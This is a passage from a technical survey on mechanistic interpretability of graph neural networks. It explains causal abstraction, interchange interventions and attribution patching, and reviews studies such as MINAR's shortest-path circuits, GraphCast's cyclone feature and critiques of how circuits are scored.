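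The reply is convincing if the new graphs resemble the test graphs and people can use the rules, but neither is certain. AXSGC's 77 rules for Cora have about eight conditions each, and a program, not a person, measured their fidelity. For unfamiliar graphs, or for changes to the model itself, the prediction depends on how the model computes its answer, and finding that out requires intervening on its internal states.

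## Causal explanations of the model's internal computation

An algorithm that describes how a model computes its answers applies to every input, so it is a global explanation. Each of its intermediate steps also implies a causal claim about how the output would change if that step produced a different value. Researchers can test these claims by changing values inside the network.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

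*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network's weights already contain every causal fact about it, but not in a form people can understand. Causal abstraction defines when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful summary of the network. In its basic version, we match each variable of the algorithm to a set of units in the network, with no unit in two sets. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to its units.

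*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) turns this condition into an experiment. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the values at $L$. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the values at $L$ with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If $L$ held $z$ instead, the output would be 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

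This replacement is an interchange intervention. Call the input we run the base, $b$, and the input that supplies the new value the source, $s$. For a network $N$ and an algorithm $A$ whose variable $V$ we have matched to $L$, the hypothesis predicts that

$$N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A^{V \leftarrow s}(b).$$

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds:

$$\text{IIA} = P_{b,s}\big(N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

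In the example, the algorithm is an exact abstraction if the equation holds for every pair, both for the stored sum and for the stored $z$. If the accuracy is below 100%, the algorithm is at best an approximation. The inserted values come from real inputs, so each occurs in normal operation, unlike a message that a learned mask scales by 0.59. But combining a value from one input with the rest of another may still put the network in a state that does not occur in normal operation.

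Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, which trains a small model to predict some quantity from a network's internal values. Suppose the star's hub had an extra unit that counted the leaves, but the output did not depend on it. A probe could recover the number of leaves from the hub, even though swapping that unit's value would never change the output.

The method was applied to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using artificial sentences labeled by a known algorithm. A BERT model with 88% accuracy partly followed the steps of that algorithm, while a simpler network with 46% accuracy showed no sign of doing so.

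### Two algorithms for the star

One algorithm for the star stores the numbers of blue and red leaves and compares them at the end. Another stores only the difference. Both give the same output for every star, so we could not use a rule fidelity score to determine which one a model uses.

The base is our star, with five blue and three red leaves, and the source is a star with seven blue and five red leaves. Both have a difference of 2, and both are "positive".

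| Value taken from the source | Algorithm with two counts | Algorithm with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 3 = 2, positive | 2, positive |
| Blue count | 7 − 3 = 4, positive | Doesn't exist |
| Red count | 5 − 5 = 0, negative | Doesn't exist |
| Difference | Not stored | 2, positive |

Suppose we have two trained networks, each with two units at the hub. In the first, one unit holds the blue count and the other the red count, and the output is "positive" if the blue count is larger. In the other network, each unit holds half the difference, and the output is "positive" if the two units add up to more than 0. We suspect that the second unit holds the red count, and we test this by overwriting it with its value from the source. The first network computes 5 − 5 = 0 and switches to "negative", as the two-count algorithm predicts. The other computes 1 + 1 = 2 and stays "positive",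 so our hypothesis is wrong for that network.

A single pair is enough to refute the wrong hypothesis here, but an average over many pairs can make it look good. On random stars with 6 to 12 leaves, drawn as in the earlier examples, its interchange intervention accuracy is 81%. An abstraction can also be exact on one set of inputs and fail on a larger one. If all stars have eight leaves, the accuracy is 100%, and that score is correct. Half the difference is then 4 minus the red count, so the unit does hold the red count on those stars.

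The reverse hypothesis, that the hub stores a difference, passes on both networks if we match the variable to both units together, because swapping the whole hub state gives the source's output whatever the hub contains. The difference algorithm is a true but coarser description of the first network.

If we replace the hub's value with its value from another star, the model outputs the other star's label whether the hub sums its messages or averages them, so we can't distinguish the two by swapping. We can instead read the hub's value directly.

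### From patching to attribution

Interchange interventions need a hypothesis to test. If nobody has one, a common first step is to look for a circuit, the small part of the network that carries out the computation. Most methods for this build on activation patching. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the importance of a set of components $S$ for an input $x$ as

$$M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

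where $M$ is some measure of the output and $\tilde h_S$ are the replacement values. These usually come from a corrupted input, which lacks the information of interest, but some researchers use zeros or averages. If they come from another input, this is an interchange intervention without a stated algorithm.

Patching every connection takes one run of the model per connection, and even a small network has thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It multiplies the change in a unit's value between the clean and corrupted inputs by the slope of the loss.

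In the first star network, let the corrupted star have three blue and five red leaves. Patching the unit that holds the blue count changes the sum from 2 to 3 − 3 = 0, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.50, a drop of 0.38. The slope of the probability at a sum of 2 is 0.105, and the blue count changes by 2, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 0.21. A refined version averages the slope over a series of inputs between the clean and corrupted ones. The average slope here is 0.19, which gives the correct drop of 0.38, although both versions are approximations in general.

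### MINAR

Researchers developed these techniques mainly for language models. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) adapt them to GNNs and believe they are the first to automate the search for circuits in GNNs. They represent the model as a "computation graph", with a node for each unit and a link for each weight between two units. This graph is separate from the input graph.

A GNN complicates the scoring because all nodes share the same weights. A unit in a language model's final layer produces one value for each word position, and a unit in a GNN produces one for each node of the input, however many there are. MINAR keeps a single copy of each unit and averages the scores over the nodes:

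$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ is the value of unit $i$ at node $v$, $z_i'^{\,v}$ is its value for the corrupted graph, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss at $v$ changes with unit $j$. MINAR then averages over many graphs and takes the absolute value.

The average suits a circuit meant to work on all graphs, but it doesn't show where a unit matters. In the star, the unit with the sum affects the output only at the hub, so averaging over the nine nodes divides its score by nine.

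The connections with the highest scores may not fit together, since one can lead to a unit that has no other selected connection. MINAR therefore builds circuits out of complete paths:

1. It takes the highest-scoring connection that isn't yet in the circuit.
2. It finds the path from an input to an output that runs through this connection and has the highest total score.
3. It adds the whole path to the circuit, and repeats until it has done this a chosen number of times.

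The result is always a working network in its own right, so one can run it alone or remove it and run the rest.

### A circuit for shortest paths

The main test used a task with a well-known algorithm. Bellman–Ford finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. The source starts with an estimate of 0 and the others with a very large number, here 1,000. In each step, every node updates its estimate:

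$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big),$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and each node counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. This is very close to message passing with a minimum as the aggregator. He and colleagues trained a two-layer GNN of this kind, enough for two steps, on a few graphs with at most six nodes. They tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed the model to use as few of them as possible.

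For the corrupted graphs, they set every edge length to 0 and swapped the starting values, giving the source 1,000 and all other nodes 0. MINAR found a circuit with 10 of the model's 18,240 connections. When the circuit ran alone, its test loss, based on relative errors in the distances, was 0.0545, slightly better than the full model's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the loss to about 21,871. The 10 connections are therefore sufficient and necessary for the model's performance. They also match the smallest possible circuit, which Nerem and colleagues derived mathematically in 2025.

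No method in the field has come closer to a complete explanation than this, but the case was easy. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights, without patching, found the same 10 because training had already shrunk nearly all the other weights.

The experiment also doesn't fully test causal abstraction. He and colleagues show that the circuit is enough to produce the right distances, and one can read the algorithm from its few weights, but they don't report swapping intermediate values. Such a test would be simple. Suppose the source is 3 away from node A, and A is 4 away from node B. After one step A's estimate is 3, and after two steps B's is 7. If we overwrite the unit that holds A's first estimate with a value that stands for 5, the model should give 9 for B.

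When the researchers removed the rule that each node counts as its own neighbour, the model had to compare a node's old estimate with the best new one by itself. The circuit then had 17 connections, and its weights approximately computed

$$\min(a, b) = a - \max(0,\, a - b).$$

They worked this out by inspecting the weights by hand. MINAR reduced the thousands of connections to few enough for a person to examine, but it didn't supply the interpretation.

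### The circuit shrinks after the model has learned

The full model did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training. The 10 connections of the final circuit did not work on their own until about round 3,000. Applied to earlier versions of the model, MINAR found larger circuits:

| Training round | Connections in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
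| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| Final model | 10 | 0.0545 |

Other researchers have found models that first memorise their training data and later discard the parts that did the memorising. The extra connections here don't seem to have been for memorising, since the model needed them to compute distances on new graphs. Training then replaced a large version of the computation with a compact one. In the model without the neighbour rule, the smallest circuit appeared only at about round 18,000 of 20,000.

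This means that the same predictions can come from a model that is easy to explain globally or from one that isn't, depending on when training stopped. Accuracy alone gave little reason to continue training after round 1,000.

### A shortcut for reachability

He and colleagues then trained a model jointly to predict distances, as before, and whether each node was reachable from the source within two steps. The textbook method for the reachability task is breadth-first search, which marks the source, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and ignores edge lengths. The model received a separate input for this task and classified every test node correctly.

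MINAR's circuit for both tasks had 11 of 18,432 connections, just one more than the circuit for distances. The model wasn't running a separate search. Its score for "reachable" was

$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463,$$

where $h$ is the unit that represents the distance. The score is above 0 if $h$ is less than about 9. The model in effect calls a node reachable if its distance is small, which works because unreached nodes still have a distance near 1,000.

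The circuit alone classified 98.3% of the test nodes correctly. Removing it reduced accuracy to 82.0%, the same as calling every node reachable. The researchers emphasise that even their large test set, with graphs far bigger than those used in training, couldn't reveal the shortcut. According to the formula, a test with long enough edges would reveal it, because $h$ should rise above 9 for nodes next to the source and the model should call them unreachable. An explanation based on internal values can thus predict a failure on untested inputs, whereas a rule fitted to the model's test predictions would have reproduced their perfect score.

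### Shared parts across seven tasks

The last experiment used one GNN for seven graph tasks. Each task had its own small input and output layers, but all seven shared a central network with 99,712 connections. The model trained on graphs with up to 16 nodes, and the accuracies below are for 80-node graphs.

| Task | Accuracy | Information removed from the corrupted graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.3% | Source, node positions |
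| Depth-first search | 36.4% | Source, node positions |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 81.5% | Source, node positions, edge lengths |
| Bellman–Ford shortest paths | 82.6% | Source, node positions, edge lengths |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 48.2% | Source, node positions, edge lengths |
| Articulation points | 97.4% | Node positions |
| Bridges | 88.2% | Node positions |

An articulation point is a node whose removal would disconnect the graph, and a bridge is an edge with the same property. "Positions" are numbers that order the nodes.

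He et al. compared circuits that each contained less than 1% of the connections. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the total weight of their shared connections divided by the total weight of all connections in either circuit. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford overlapped considerably. So did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The standard algorithms for finding articulation points and bridges use depth-first search. He et al. suggest that such sharing may explain why training a GNN on related tasks together helps it with each of them.

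The overlap is weaker evidence of shared algorithms than it seems. Dijkstra and Bellman–Ford are different algorithms for the same problem, and the model had the same inputs and required output for both, so nothing required it to compute them differently. Those two and Prim are also the only tasks with edge lengths, so some of the shared connections may only carry that input. The model is also very unlikely to have learned depth-first search, since it gets only 36% of the answers right on larger graphs. MINAR also lost its advantage over simpler methods in this experiment, where the plain gradient of the loss with respect to each weight often found better circuits than attribution patching did.

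### Fixed links in the corrupted graphs

MINAR corrupts a graph by changing its node and edge features while keeping every edge in place, so each internal value in the clean graph has a counterpart in the corrupted one. As a result, the method never tests how the model responds to the graph's structure.

The problem is most obvious for articulation points and bridges. Whether a node is an articulation point depends only on the links, but the corruption removes only the node positions and leaves the links unchanged. A high score therefore marks a connection that carries information about positions, and a connection that carries information about the links could score close to 0. He and colleagues acknowledge that one could also alter the structure, particularly for these tasks.

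The same applies to the star. If we recolour leaves but never add or remove any, the mean is always the sum divided by eight. A model that takes the sum and one that takes the mean then have proportional responses to every corruption, because the number of edges, which matters only to the second, never changes.

Changing the edges is harder, because a message along a deleted edge has no counterpart in the altered graph. Some internal values can still be swapped between graphs with different edges. The swap between a star with eight leaves and a star with twelve worked because each has exactly one hub, and the vector for a whole graph, after readout, can be swapped between any two graphs. For nodes inside two different molecules, researchers would have to decide which atoms correspond, and the result could depend on that decision. They could also delete an edge from the input, as in the single-edge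 experiments, and then restore internal values one at a time to see which of them carried the edge's effect.

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the model's final classifier to the node states after each round of message passing. In the paper's example, a GNN classifies a fraudulent review correctly after the first round and wrongly after the second, so the mistake arises in the second round. However, the explanation for each layer is still a subgraph of the input. The final classifier was also trained only on the last layer's states, so it may be unreliable on earlier ones.

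### Features in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, is a GNN with 36.7 million parameters and an internal graph of 40,962 nodes that covers the globe. Every node has a state of 512 numbers in each of 16 rounds of message passing. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for meaningful patterns in these states in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*.

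Single units in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each node state $v_i$ as a combination of only a few of them:

$$v_i \approx W\alpha_i + b, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ entries of } \alpha_i \text{ not equal to } 0.$$

The columns of $W$ are the features, and $\alpha_i$ records how active each one is at node $i$. The most closely examined version had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at a node, and used the states after the eighth round.

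Some features followed the time of day or the season, and others tracked heavy rainfall or long bands of moist air called atmospheric rivers. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast has no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette conclude that the model must infer it, but stress that they show only a correlation. Some features were artefacts that traced the pattern of GraphCast's grid. A GraphCast with random weights also had features with daily and yearly cycles, so those cycles reflect the weather data and not anything the model learned. Most features of the random-weight model marked regions of the globe.

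One feature was active almost only near tropical cyclones. It detected cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers multiplied its activity by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast for Hurricane Ida, which had no effect where the feature was inactive. They left the rest of each node state unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

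Raising the feature made the predicted storm stronger and lowering it made the storm weaker, with larger changes having larger effects. At a factor of 1.5, the storm grew without limit, which no real storm could do. In the other forecasts, it followed roughly its usual path and died down over land. For moderate changes, the wind speeds also still matched the pressure differences around the eye, as physics requires.

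This is good evidence that the feature affects the storm's predicted strength, but it is less clear what the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette had worried that it might only detect strong rotation in the air, and this result doesn't rule that out, because increasing a rotation signal would probably strengthen a hurricane too. They also note that the physically consistent winds may come from later layers correcting the disturbance. A single feature is at most one variable of an algorithm, and nobody has yet shown how GraphCast computes this one from the input or how later layers use it.

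### Attention graphs

In a graph transformer, a node can receive messages from every other node, linked or not, and learned attention weights determine how much each message counts. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine these weights into one picture of where information flows. Each layer has several sets of weights, called heads, which they average. They then multiply the resulting matrices of successive layers:

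$$\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{A}_2\, \mathbb{A}_1$$

If node $i$ gives node $j$ a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and $j$ gives node $k$ a weight of 0.4 in the first, this path adds 0.2 to the flow from $k$ to $i$.

El and colleagues trained several kinds of model on seven node classification data sets. In models that could attend freely, the strongest attention links barely overlapped with the links of the input graph (F1 scores below 4%). In models with a built-in bias toward nearby nodes, the scores ranged from 28% to 86%. In the free models, all the other nodes attended strongly to a few "reference nodes", and El and colleagues suggest that these models classify a node by comparing it with them. In the models biased toward nearby nodes, each node often attended mainly to itself. These two kinds of model had similar accuracy on data sets where linked nodes usually belong to different classes.

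These are hypotheses about algorithms, and attention weights alone can't confirm them. If the star's hub gave each leaf a weight of 1/8, the attention graph would be the same whether a leaf was blue, red or grey, even though a grey leaf has no effect on the output. To test the reference nodes, one could replace their internal states with those of other nodes and see whether predictions across the graph change. El and colleagues also note that multiplying the matrices ignores the nonlinear steps between layers, and that their models had at most two layers and two heads.

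### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can have more than one sufficient circuit for a task, although the phrase "the circuit" assumes there is only one. The star network with half the difference in each unit has at least two, because either unit alone has the same sign as the full sum and gives the right label for every star. Each unit is therefore sufficient and neither is necessary, so two runs of a search could easily return different circuits.

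Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same thing in language models. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the results suggest that the models handle both in a similar way. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared reached at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Interchange interventions showed that internal values from one group of words worked in the other.

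They answer the doubt by arguing that many circuits can carry out the same computation, so a difference in structure isn't evidence of a different mechanism. The five MINAR circuits from different random starts fit this view, since they used different units to compute shortest paths. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task with two separate rules, where the circuits differed in function as well as structure. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. Their argument also weakens El and colleagues' inference that different attention patterns mean different algorithms.

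Several interpretations can also fit the same network, and this problem is harder to answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of toy models in which several circuits, and several matches between algorithm and network, all passed the usual tests. Suppose the star's hub has one unit for the total number of leaves, $t$, and one for the number of blue leaves minus the number of red, $d$, and the output depends only on $d$. The red count is then $(t - d)/2$. The more general version of causal abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper allows a variable to be spread over several units like this. If we change $t$ and $d$ together so that the red count becomes 5 and the blue count stays at 5, $d$ becomes 0 and the output turns "negative". The two-count algorithm passes, even though the output never uses $t$. Whether we can say this network stores two counts therefore depends on which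 matches we allow.

### Scores that prefer the wrong circuit

A second doubt concerns the scores researchers use to choose among circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing all signals from outside it. This gives the circuit's own units unusual inputs, just as an explanatory subgraph is an unusual input for a GNN. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether this leads to wrong choices by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They counted how often the circuit that scored better on the usual measure reproduced the model's answers less well on new inputs.

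Four of the 14 tasks came from language models with published circuits, and ten from small models with known mechanisms. When values from other inputs replaced the signals from outside the circuit, the score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. With zeros as replacements, this error rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% for one language task. In one of the small models, the score with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons, and these higher-ranked altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. For circuits from four automated search methods, including both kinds of attribution patching, the error rate was between 13.2% and 24.4% even with values from other inputs.

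Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected wrong choices, which suggests that the unusual inputs caused many of them. But Geng and colleagues' measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it isn't a perfect standard either.

MINAR tests a circuit by removing all other weights, which is similar to replacing outside signals with zeros. This is hardly a concern for shortest paths, because the 10 connections alone compute correct distances on 300 test graphs. In the seven-task model, the circuits are small parts of a much denser network, so their ranking could be wrong in the way that Geng and colleagues describe.

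### Beyond small algorithmic models

The complete explanations cover models that learned a textbook algorithm under strong pressure to use few weights. Researchers knew in advance which algorithm to look for, and each intermediate value had an obvious meaning. Interventions on internal values have also worked in GraphCast, a large GNN that people use, but they identified one influential feature rather than an algorithm. None of these studies examines a molecule classifier, the kind of model on which most other GNN explanations have been tried.

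The neuron-level concepts described earlier could provide hypotheses about such a classifier. Suppose a unit is active at nitrogen atoms in nitro groups. If the model uses this unit to recognise the group, setting the unit to its value at a nitrogen atom outside a nitro group should change the prediction in the same way as replacing the group in the input. Researchers could test this on many pairs of molecules and report how often the two changes agree. Success would establish one step of the computation. To explain the whole algorithm, they would also need to know how the model combines the nitro group with everything else it detects, and there is no textbook algorithm for mutagenicity to compare it with.
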